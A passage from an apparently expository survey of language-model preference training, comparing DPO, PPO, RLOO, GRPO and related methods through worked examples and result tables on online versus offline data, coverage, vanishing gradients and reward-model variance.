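Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that is larger the worse the policy currently ranks the pair. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5 (before multiplying by β). The weight falls to 0.27 when the chosen response's implicit reward is one point higher than the rejected one's, and rises to 0.73 when it is one point lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

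Neither of the two breaks in the gradient arises here. The labeller's click only determines which response counts as y_w, so it is a fixed target. The text is already in the dataset, so no tokens need to be sampled. The policy only has to compute the probability of that text, which changes smoothly with the parameters.

The expected reward has a gradient, which the score-function estimator has approximated since 1992. It is therefore slightly misleading when Rafailov and colleagues say that reinforcement learning is usually used because language is discrete, which makes the objective "not differentiable". DPO removes the need to estimate the reward's gradient from samples.

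The drawback is that the policy never samples its own responses during training. The probabilities of responses outside the dataset may still change, but only as a side effect of updates on responses in the dataset.

DPO did better than PPO in its first tests on summarization. On Reddit posts, with a 6-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. Human judges chose DPO's Reddit summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues had barely tuned DPO, but the comparison also depends on how well they tuned PPO, which later turned out to matter a great deal.

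### Whether RLHF is reinforcement learning

Panchenko's *RLHF without RL* (2024), a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, argued that if supervised learning can optimise the same objective, perhaps RLHF was never really reinforcement learning. One objection was the familiar one that RLHF is a contextual bandit at best. Panchenko was more troubled that no data arrive from outside during training, because the responses come from the policy itself and the scores come from a network fitted to old comparisons. Popular RLHF software barely mentions environments. DPO was also practical at scale, as developers had already used it to train Tülu 2, a 70-billion-parameter model.

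Panchenko concluded that RLHF is not online reinforcement learning. But he expected planning and search to matter where a real environment can supply new information, as in tool use or robotics.

Swamy and colleagues later proved a formal version of the equivalence. If reward models and policies can represent the same set of rewards, and training finds the exact optimum for both, then fitting a reward model and finding its best policy gives the same result as fitting the policy directly. Both methods produce the policy whose implicit rewards make the labellers' choices most probable. With a reference model, the theorem also requires that the network can represent the best policy.

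The same paper contains the best reply to Panchenko, which is that computing a policy's implicit reward takes only logarithms, but finding the best policy for a reward means solving a reinforcement learning problem. A reward model only scores finished text, while a policy has to account for all the possible endings when it chooses the first token.

For example, suppose an answer can start with "Sunlight" or "Air", and each start has two possible endings. The two "Sunlight" answers have rewards of 0 and 2, and both "Air" answers have a reward of 1. A reward model only has to score these four texts. If β = 1 and the reference model gives all four equal probability, the best policy weights "Sunlight" by e^0 + e^2 = 8.39 and "Air" by e^1 + e^1 = 5.44, so it starts with "Sunlight" 61% of the time. For real responses, each sum covers an enormous number of endings. The logarithm of such a sum is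 a value of the *soft Q-function*, and a policy trained with DPO has to learn these values directly.

So RLHF gets no new facts from outside, but it does involve planning over a sequence of choices. Treating the whole response as a single arm of a slot machine hides this planning, because the policy has to construct the response one choice at a time. Whether RLHF counts as reinforcement learning depends on which of these features defines the term. Panchenko is right under the definition that Belomestny and colleagues use, in which an agent discovers unknown rules by acting.

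The practical question is whether sampling is worth the computation. If the equivalence held for real networks, it would not be.

### Online and offline training on the same comparisons

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, varied only the source of the training pairs. They used the IPO loss, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target. Offline policies trained on a fixed dataset of comparisons, while online policies trained on pairs of their own current responses, labelled by a preference model trained on that same dataset. An 11-billion-parameter model provided the original labels and evaluated the results, like Gao and colleagues' gold model. Most policies had 770 million parameters.

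The four tasks were Reddit summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Online policies generally had higher win rates at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and their best win rates were higher on all four tasks. The advantage was larger for summaries and helpfulness. Both kinds of policy eventually over-optimised.

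The researchers tested whether online training does better because the policy sees more varied responses. They saved every pair that an online run had produced, shuffled them and trained an offline policy on the result. Although this policy saw the same responses and labels as the online one, it did little better than the ordinary offline policy, except on Chatbot Arena. Shuffling the pairs only slightly did no harm. The benefit of online training seemed to come from using pairs that resembled what the policy was writing at the time.

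Better examples didn't help much either. An offline policy trained on pairs of responses generated by the final online policy improved only slightly on its starting model. Pairs were more useful when at least one response came from the starting model, even though those responses were worse.

Offline policies classified the original comparisons correctly 60% to 70% of the time and online policies less than 50%, but the online policies wrote better responses. Increasing the policy size to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap but did not close it.

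The importance of fresh samples depends partly on the loss. When the policy was trained only to imitate the better response in each pair, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with PPO and also tested iterative DPO, in which the policy generates new responses, a reward model or test suite labels them, and DPO trains on the result. The safety results below are for Llama 2 7B, and the programming results are for Code Llama 34B.

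| Measure | Supervised start | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness, relative to a published model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| Introductory programming problems solved within five attempts | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Competition problems solved within five attempts | 3.9% | not tested | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests problems solved with ten submissions | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

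On a chat task, GPT-4 judged PPO's answers better than DPO's 42% of the time and worse 30% of the time, with 28% ties. PPO's lead over iterative DPO was smaller, at 36% to 28%. Sampling thus closed some of the gap, though iterative DPO's safe answers were no more helpful than DPO's.

The programming results are the most dramatic but the least informative about reward models, because the reward came from running each program on tests. PPO therefore received new information about every program it wrote. Plain DPO learned only from correct and incorrect programs already in the dataset, and after training it wrote meaningless code.

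Xu and colleagues also found that PPO's performance depends heavily on its settings. With small batches and no normalisation, PPO cut the share of introductory problems solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the score-based weights on its updates, using larger batches and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised the share to 44.4%. Weak PPO baselines may therefore partly explain DPO's better results in early comparisons. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same loss on both sides of their comparison.

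### Where the probability goes

DPO can satisfy every comparison in its data and still produce a bad policy. Xu and colleagues give an example with three responses. The reference model writes the first two half the time each and never writes the third. The only comparison favours the first over the second. The DPO loss depends on the ratio between those two probabilities, so it is at its minimum when the second is zero, even if the policy writes the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time. The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective never writes the third response, because it gives zero probability to any response the reference model never writes.

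Song, Swamy and colleagues showed in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) that this can happen even when the implicit rewards are nearly exact. In the example of A and B, the ideal probabilities are 0.35 and 0.65, and β = 0.5. If training leaves both implicit rewards too low by 0.01, both probabilities shrink by 2%, and the missing 2% goes to responses outside the data. The policy still ranks A and B perfectly. But if it gives that 2% to a response that the reference model writes one time in a million, that response becomes 20,000 times more likely. If the reference model never writes it, the KL divergence is infinite.

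Whether DPO is safe therefore depends on *coverage*, which Song and colleagues define using the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). *Global coverage* requires this ratio to stay below some constant C for every response and every possible policy, so the reference model must give at least a modest probability to every response that any policy might write. Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy. When global coverage holds, DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to C times the square root of its average squared reward error.

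RLHF needs only *local coverage*, which limits the ratio for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. This weaker condition is enough because RLHF's penalty applies to whatever the policy generates. The reference model's penalty is zero, so the best policy's penalty can't exceed its gain in reward over the reference model. If all scores lie between −R and R, that gain is at most 2R, and the KL divergence is at most 2R/β. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.5, the limit is 4.

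This guarantee fails if the reward model can output unbounded scores, and the probability ratios for rare responses can be very large even when the KL divergence is small.

Song and colleagues turned the analysis into a method called HyPO. It trains on the fixed comparisons with DPO but also uses unscored samples from the current policy to measure and penalise its KL divergence. On Reddit summaries judged by GPT-4, HyPO raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's win rates varied by about 2.5 points between runs, so its gain is less certain. In the larger model, the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. Sampling can therefore help even when it is used only to measure and limit the policy's drift. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO, so drift probably accounts for only part of the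 difference between DPO and PPO.

These results are consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that data coverage could not explain the online advantage. That study tested the variety of the training pairs, and even with varied pairs, offline training doesn't check the text a policy writes outside them.

Coverage also bears on a strange pattern that several groups have seen in DPO. Training often makes the chosen responses less likely, and the rejected ones even less likely. Tang and colleagues found this in all their runs, most strongly in the offline ones. The lost probability must go to responses outside the dataset. Song and colleagues show that this can be desirable. If every response in the data is mediocre, a network that generalises well may shift probability towards a better response that no labeller saw, though one that generalises badly may shift it towards a worse one.

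### Testing explanations for the online advantage

Swamy and colleagues studied why sampling from the policy helps if it creates no information about preferences. They ran tests on Reddit summaries with Pythia, a family of small open models, and used DPO for both offline and online training. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new comparison. The policy and the reward model started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same human comparisons.

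This closely matched the conditions of their equivalence theorem, so the two methods should have performed equally well. But GPT-4o preferred the online summaries more often, by about 10 to 12 points across different amounts of training data. An online round also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO. Training offline for longer did not account for the difference.

They then went through the existing explanations:

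| Proposed explanation | Evidence that it is not the whole story |
|---|---|
| Samples from the current policy are valuable in themselves, as Tang and colleagues concluded | The labels come from a reward model that learned from the old comparisons, so the samples are redundant in theory |
| Offline training fails to keep the policy near the reference model, as Song and colleagues argued | The gap remained when both methods used the same regularisation, and adding a KL penalty to DPO closes it only partly |
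| Redundant samples make the best policy easier to find, as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier | Adding prompts until the online dataset was nearly three times as large barely improved the win rate |
| Reward models can learn from more varied data than policies can | An online round still improved the offline policy when all the human-style comparisons used samples from one supervised model |
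| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses | They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, and the explanation gives no reason for that |

This evidence varies in strength. The case against the first explanation is theoretical, and redundant information can still make learning much easier. The Sudoku test addresses this possibility only for extra prompts. The single-model experiment, in which GPT-4o chose the winners, gives Tang and colleagues some support, because online DPO that started from the supervised model did only about as well as offline DPO. The offline data already consisted of that model's own samples, so fresh ones added little at first. Swamy and colleagues say they can't rule out that these factors contribute.

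### Easier to judge than to write

Their preferred explanation is a *generation–verification gap*, meaning that good answers are harder to produce than to recognise. In a maze, for example, you can judge a route by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one, a policy must choose the right turn at every junction.

Swamy and colleagues also assume that neural networks can learn simpler functions from fewer examples, even when the network is large enough to represent complicated ones. Under this assumption, a reward model learns a fairly simple rule that fits the comparisons, and the online stage looks for the best policy under that rule. On this account, two-stage training has an advantage because it chooses from a smaller set of policies. Offline training has to choose from all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but aren't optimal for any simple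 rule. Swamy and colleagues proved that offline training would give the same answer if it could be restricted to the smaller set, but no one knows how to impose that restriction without first training a reward model.

Some evidence suggests that summaries are easy to judge. When reward models picked the best of several summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

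The explanation also implies that online training should stop helping in some cases, such as when the text is very short. Writing a couple of words takes little planning, so it should be about as easy as judging them. The researchers had models write two-word summaries, less than a tenth of the usual maximum length, and used GPT-4o for the comparisons. The online round raised the win rate by about one point at best.

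Another test used a reward as complicated as the policy. It replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a human-written one. To compute that score, a reward model must in effect memorise the human summaries, and a model that has memorised them can also write them. The online round brought no improvement. Another pass of offline training raised the score slightly, so the policy had not reached a ceiling.

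These are the strongest results in the paper because the hypothesis could have failed both tests, but they don't fully isolate the cause. Two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve. A reward model that has to memorise thousands of summaries may also be inaccurate, and then optimising against it would not help, however hard the summaries are to write.

The advantage should also vanish with unlimited comparisons, because they would determine the right policy in every situation and leave nothing for a reward model to simplify. Within their dataset, however, Swamy and colleagues found that the advantage stayed roughly constant as they increased the number of comparisons. They expect a larger advantage in tasks that require longer planning, such as conversations with several turns.

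### A model that recognises answers it cannot write

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, challenged one part of this account. Like Swamy and colleagues, they started from the observation that a policy's implicit reward tends to judge responses less accurately than a separate reward model does. But they disputed the natural explanation that the policy has to learn the harder job of writing in order to judge.

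They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on pairs of correct and incorrect routes. Its implicit reward was higher for the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model. The Pythia model produced no correct routes when asked to write them.

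The formula for the best policy shows how a policy can rank a good response correctly but almost never write it. In the earlier example, B's probability rose only from one in a million to about seven in a million, but that was enough to give B an implicit reward one point higher than A's.

Razin and colleagues trace the lower accuracy of implicit rewards to their reliance on exact wording. Raising the implicit reward of one response may not raise that of a paraphrase, and can lower it. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the text, which tends to be similar for sentences with similar meanings. In tests on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, ordinary reward models stayed more accurate when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses. When the topic changed to mathematics or code, implicit rewards did as well or better.

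This undermines the claim that policies judge poorly *because* writing is hard. It does not settle Swamy and colleagues' central claim, that a simple reward model helps to find a better policy. The Hamiltonian result may even support that claim, since it shows how much work can remain after a model has learned to judge. It also fits Tang and colleagues' finding that offline policies judged better than online ones but wrote worse.

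*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) predicts that training against a reward model does better when the reward model can represent the true preferences but the policy cannot represent the best response distribution. It predicts that direct training does better when the reward model is the more limited of the two. Experiments with GPT-2 agreed with both predictions. In a further test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, learning a separate reward had a larger advantage when there were fewer comparisons. This is consistent with the idea that learning a reward takes fewer examples, although Swamy and colleagues saw no such trend in the gap they measured.

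Fresh samples have a clearer benefit when they also receive fresh labels. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that repeated rounds of DPO on newly labelled samples can converge much faster than training on a fixed dataset. Each round improves the policy, so its next samples cover good responses better and the comparisons between them are more informative. The proof does not require the exploration bonuses that other papers add to DPO.

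Online preference training needs a model that can already write useful responses. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes this training as mainly reshaping what a model already does, because the comparisons can include only responses the model produces.

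## 2023 to 2026: simpler policy gradients and rewards that vary too little

Policies trained on their own samples usually outperform those trained on a fixed set of comparisons, but sampling takes more compute. PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, accounted for part of the extra compute. John Schulman and colleagues published it in 2017 for general reinforcement learning tasks, where actions can have unpredictable effects and rewards can arrive at any moment. From 2023, several groups removed most of its parts and found that language models trained about as well, or better. However, neither PPO nor its simpler replacements can learn from a batch of responses that all get the same score.

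### How PPO works

PPO extends the score-function estimator with a limit on how far one batch of responses can move the policy and a learned estimate of the expected reward.

The limit is there because PPO can use each batch for several updates. After the first update, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with a ratio f, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. For each token, training maximises:

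min( f · A, clip(f, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

Here A is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected, and "clip" keeps f between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the token had a probability of 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.12 and then stays flat, so the token stops contributing to the gradient. If the advantage is negative, the token stops contributing once its probability falls to 0.08. At the first update every ratio is 1, and the gradient is the same as the score-function estimator's.

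The learned estimate comes from another network, the *value model*, which reads the prompt and the text so far and predicts the final reward. One way to compute a token's advantage is to take the change in this prediction when the token is added. Suppose the value model predicts 0.5 before the first token of a three-token response, 0.7 before the second and 0.4 before the third, and the finished response scores 1.0. The advantages are then 0.2, −0.3 and 0.6. This method gives each token its own advantage, but wrong predictions bias the gradient.

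The other way subtracts each prediction from the final reward, which gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6. These estimates are noisier, but they are right on average however bad the value model is, because each prediction depends only on earlier text and so acts as an ordinary baseline. PPO has a setting, λ, that blends the two methods: 0 gives the first and 1 gives the second.

### What a language model can do without

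The value model adds substantial memory use and computation because it is usually about as large as the policy and also needs training. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *ReMax*, estimate that it takes up roughly half of PPO's GPU memory. They also cite timings for a 13-billion-parameter model whose reinforcement learning stage took 10.8 hours, compared with about 2.5 hours for supervised fine-tuning and reward modelling together.

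Some researchers argue that language models hardly need a value model, which predicts the final reward before an episode ends. In robotics or a board game, playing an episode to the end can be slow and the result may depend on chance, so a prediction saves time and averages out luck. A language model with fewer than 10 billion parameters can finish a response and have it scored in about three seconds. Appending a chosen token involves no chance, and the reward model scores only the finished response. The training program can therefore use the actual score instead of a prediction.

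*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) tested PPO's parts one at a time. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell steadily as λ decreased, so the value model's noise reduction didn't make up for the bias it added. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average. Turning clipping off did no harm, and neither did also removing the ratio.

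They attribute this result to the starting policy. Earlier studies in which the score-function estimator failed on text started from random or weak networks. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, a model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its gradient estimates vary less and PPO's precautions are less necessary.

Ahmadian and colleagues also treat the whole response as one action. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that this doesn't bias the gradient, even though a single score doesn't show which words were good. Suppose every token has its own hidden reward and the response's score is their sum. A token cannot change the rewards of the tokens before it, so those rewards act as a baseline, and their effect on that token's gradient averages to zero. The single score is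 still a noisier signal than the hidden rewards would be. He, Xia and colleagues conjecture that PPO's value model keeps a theoretical advantage here, because it supplies a separate baseline for each position in the text.

### Baselines from other responses

Without a value model, the program needs another baseline. Three methods get one by sampling more responses to the same prompt.

| Method | Advantage of response y_i |
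|---|---|
| ReMax | r(y_i) − r(ŷ), where ŷ is the response from always taking the most probable token |
| Leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO) | r(y_i) − average reward of the other k − 1 samples |
| GRPO | (r(y_i) − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards |

ReMax uses the baseline that self-critical training had used for image captions in 2016. It removes an arbitrary offset in the scores. In the earlier example, response A had a probability of 0.8 and a reward of 10, and B had a probability of 0.2 and a reward of 11. A is the more probable response, so the baseline is 10, and the variance of the gradient estimate falls from 18.66 to 0.1024. With rewards of 0 and 1 the baseline is 0 and changes nothing. (Li and colleagues prove that, with two responses, their baseline lowers the variance as long as the better one has a probability of at most one half. As this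 case shows, the result needs positive rewards.)

To compare RLOO and GRPO, suppose four samples score 1, 0, 0 and 0. RLOO gives the first an advantage of 1 and the others −1/3 each. Subtracting the group average of 0.25 instead gives 0.75 and −0.25, which are the RLOO values multiplied by three quarters. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, 0.43, to get 1.73 and −0.58. Apart from the three-quarters scaling, this division is the only difference between the two baselines. GRPO also keeps PPO's clipped ratio and gives every token in a response the same advantage.

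In tests with Llama 2 7B, Li and colleagues found that ReMax and PPO reached the same average reward, 5.13. On four GPUs, PPO needed to move some of its data off the GPUs to avoid running out of memory, and one pass through the training data took 6.0 hours. ReMax took 2.8 hours with the same technique and 2.4 hours without it. GPT-4 preferred ReMax's answers to PPO's on 63.6% of 805 questions, but ReMax's answers tended to be longer (178 tokens against 132 on the test set for the main training data), which may have influenced GPT-4's choices.

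Ahmadian and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare each method's responses with reference responses from the datasets. RAFT, one of the methods in their table, samples several responses and trains the policy to imitate only the best one.

| Method | Reddit summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Chat, Pythia 6.9B | Chat, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, two samples | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
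| RAFT, four samples | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| REINFORCE, average of past rewards as baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

The 32-point gap between RLOO and PPO in the last column is probably due as much to this PPO run as to the algorithm. PPO's chat answers averaged 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO with four samples, so something had gone wrong in training. Xu and colleagues showed soon afterwards that PPO depends heavily on its settings. The summarization results are more believable, and even REINFORCE with a simple running average did slightly better than PPO on that task.

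*ReMax* reports that REINFORCE without a baseline failed to improve a 1.3-billion-parameter model because its gradients were too noisy. This doesn't necessarily contradict the last result, because even a running-average baseline removes most of the noise that an offset in the scores adds.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO and gives another reason to drop the value model, which is that it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token gets a reward. Trained with GRPO on 64 responses to each question, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 51.7% on the harder MATH set. These scores show that GRPO works, but not that it works better than PPO. A separate test supports using fresh samples. Training on correct answers from the current policy did about as well at first as training on those from the starting model, but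 clearly better later, once the two models had drifted apart.

By 2025 both methods were in regular use. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) names RLOO as Apple's main RLHF algorithm for both its phone and server models.

### A weak gradient and a rare response

A baseline reduces the noise in the gradient, but it cannot create a difference between responses that score the same. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that if a policy's responses to a prompt all score nearly the same, the exact gradient for that prompt is nearly zero, however much better some other response would be. For rewards between −1 and 1:

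length of the gradient ≤ 6 · L · γ · s^(2/3)

Here s is the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's own responses, L is the response length in tokens, and γ limits how strongly the network's outputs react to its parameters. The result also holds for PPO at the start of each round of updates, when all the ratios are 1. (This variation in the *reward* is different from the variance of the gradient estimate. Training needs more of the first and less of the second.)

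Suppose a good response has a reward of 1 and a probability p of 0.001, and every other response has a reward of 0. The exact gradient is again p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 here, compared with 0.16 in the earlier example, where p was 0.2.

A batch of 64 responses has a 1 − 0.999^64, or about 6%, chance of containing the good one. In the other 94% of batches, every score is 0 and so is the gradient estimate. The scores in those batches don't distinguish this prompt from one on which all possible responses are equally good. When the good response appears once, the estimate is 0.999/64, or 0.016, about sixteen times the exact gradient. Averaged over all batches, the estimate is 0.001.

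Poor exploration and a weak gradient are the same problem here, because both result from the good response having a probability of 0.001. The batches usually miss that response, and the gradient is small. Drawing a million samples would measure the gradient more accurately, but the gradient would still be about 0.001.

Even with exact gradients, a program that takes very small steps of a fixed size needs about 155 times as long to raise the good response's probability from 0.1% to 50% as from 20% to 50%. Supervised training, which gives the program the good response to imitate, makes the climb from 0.1% to 50% about 130 times faster than the exact policy gradient does, because the slope of the response's log-probability starts at 0.999. Razin and colleagues prove a similar gap for simple linear models, where reinforcement learning takes time at least on the order of 1/s² and supervised training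 takes only on the order of log(1/s).

They also tested this with small classification tasks, which have few enough possible answers to compute the exact gradient, without sampling noise. They first trained networks to spread their probability over several labels per example. Then they rewarded a single label, which for some examples was one the network had learned to avoid. Reinforcement learning made little progress on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training learned them quickly.

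The same pattern appeared in GRUE, a collection of seven text-generation datasets, with GPT-2 and T5, a model of similar size. Three datasets contained many prompts on which the starting model's responses all scored about equally badly. In one of them, NarrativeQA, the model has to answer questions about a passage, but it often continued the passage instead. PPO alone reached a reward of 0.10 on the training questions, compared with 0.54 when supervised training came first.

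The usual fixes are a higher learning rate, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output, but each gave a lower training reward than the default settings. A higher learning rate scales up the updates from all prompts equally, so prompts with near-zero gradients still contribute almost nothing compared with the rest. More random sampling produces different responses, but there are so many possible texts that hardly any of the new ones are good.

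A little supervised training before PPO did work. Using 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual training steps gave 96% of the reward reached with a full supervised stage. This fits the arithmetic, since the examples only have to make good responses common enough for the policy to find and reinforce, not teach the whole task. However, the models were small, and none of the rewards came from human feedback.

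### Why a more accurate reward model can teach more slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the better response higher. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the policy gradient depends on the gaps between them.

Suppose a policy usually writes one of three explanations of the sky. A reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, from worst to best, and gives 0 to gibberish that the policy never writes. Its ranking is perfectly accurate, but the three scores are so close that the policy learns almost nothing from them. Another reward model might give the worst explanation 0.1, the best 0.8 and the second-best 0.9. It ranks the top two in the wrong order, but it moves the policy away from the worst explanation much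 faster.

The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten. The limit applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. Best-of-n sampling differs because it only picks the highest-scoring output, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there.

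To test the theory, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO. An existing reward model served as the true reward and supplied all the labels. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset, and made a sixth by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. All the scores were on a common scale. The table leaves out two of the mixtures.

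| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on dataset responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on dataset responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

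These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and unhelpful, so the negative figure for accuracy is weak evidence about reward models in general. The advantage of a high-variance reward model also doesn't last, because with longer training the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell, another case of over-optimisation. Variance affects how fast the policy moves, but whether it moves in a useful direction depends on accuracy. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score but was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in true reward.

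The table also suggests another reason to collect fresh comparisons. Of the five reward models, the one trained on the policy's own responses was the least accurate on the public dataset, which is the sort of data that benchmarks use. But it was the most accurate on the responses it would score during training, and it separated them best. Accuracy and separation both depend on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor one for another. The public reward models did rank differently from policy to policy.

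### Groups in which every response gets the same score

GRPO's division by the standard deviation counteracts low variance in the scores, but it enlarges errors as well as real differences. Scores of 0.501, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.500 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. A reward model's scores are rarely reliable to the third decimal place, so the division may turn a meaningless difference into a full-sized update.

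If the scores are exactly equal, the formula divides zero by zero. This happens often when a program marks answers simply as right or wrong. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator, so the advantages are all zero and the group has no effect. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. This keeps useless groups out of the batch but provides no information about the dropped prompts. For the response with a probability of 0.001, groups of 64 would pass the filter 6% of the time, so the policy would have to write about 1,000 responses for every usable group. When a group passed, GRPO would give the good response an advantage of about 8, compared with about 1 from subtracting the mean alone. This would make the update larger without reducing the number of responses needed to find a good one.

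*LAD* (Li and Li, 2026) changes how advantages are used to train the policy. GRPO tends to concentrate on one high-scoring kind of answer. LAD instead trains the policy towards a target that multiplies each response's old probability by exp(A/η), where A is the response's advantage and η is a constant, so the policy can keep several good kinds of answer. Across six sets of mathematics problems, LAD averaged 40.1%, compared with 37.3% for GRPO. When all the responses in a group score the same, though, every advantage is zero, so every multiplier is 1 and the target is the old policy. LAD may still help indirectly, since a policy that keeps more varied answers should produce fewer such groups.

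*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduces Gradient-Aligned Reward (GAR), which uses the worked solutions that common mathematics datasets include but standard GRPO training ignores. For each correct response, GAR calculates the direction in which training on it would change the network's final layer, does the same for the worked solution, and measures how closely the two directions agree. Correct responses with above-average agreement earn a bonus, so responses in a group can receive different rewards even when all of them are correct. GAR improved on GRPO on four sets of competition problems and added less than 9% to the training time.

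The bonus contains information because it comes from a solution that the policy didn't write. It measures similarity to that solution, which isn't quite the same as quality. On six problems with more than one valid method, correct answers that used the expert's method had an average agreement of 0.45, compared with 0.13 for correct answers that used another method. An elegant alternative would therefore tend to miss the bonus. If the program then divides by the group's standard deviation, even tiny differences in agreement among correct answers become full-sized advantages.

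GAR also gives no bonus to wrong answers, so a policy can't earn reward by imitating the style of a solution without solving the problem. When every answer in a group is wrong, their rewards therefore stay tied, apart from small penalties for bad formatting. This happens in 94% of groups in the example with the one-in-a-thousand response. The worked solution could help in these groups too if the policy trained on it directly, as in the brief supervised stage that rescued training on NarrativeQA.

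## 2024 to 2026: choosing which responses people compare

A policy learns nothing from a batch of responses that all get the same score, and human labels can be wasted similarly. If a labeller compares two nearly identical explanations of the sky, the choice gives almost no information about what people like, but it costs as much as any other label. The usual procedure samples both responses at random from the policy, so the comparisons people make depend on what the policy already tends to write. This is called *passive exploration*. From 2024, several groups tried to choose the comparisons deliberately.

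Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) proved in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that passive exploration can fail even with only two possible responses. They analysed online DPO, which samples a pair from the current policy, collects a label, retrains on all the labels so far and repeats. If the reference model very rarely writes the better response, there is a fixed chance that every policy stays at least 1/8 below the best value of the KL-penalised objective for the first ½ · e^(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 260 rounds when β = 0.02 and about 134,000 when β = 0.01.

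A small β makes the problem worse because it lets the best policy differ more from the reference model, so a response that is extremely rare at the start can still be worth finding. Sampling from the current policy helped in the comparisons with offline DPO, but it doesn't solve this because the current policy doesn't generate that response either.

### Uncertainty, optimism and information

To choose comparisons well, a training program needs to know where its reward model might be wrong. Suppose there are three possible explanations of the sky, and the reward model reports a typical error along with each score. (An ensemble can supply this error, because its members tend to disagree about unfamiliar responses.)

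| Explanation | How often the policy writes it | Estimated score | Typical error | Score plus error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| With a joke | 1% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
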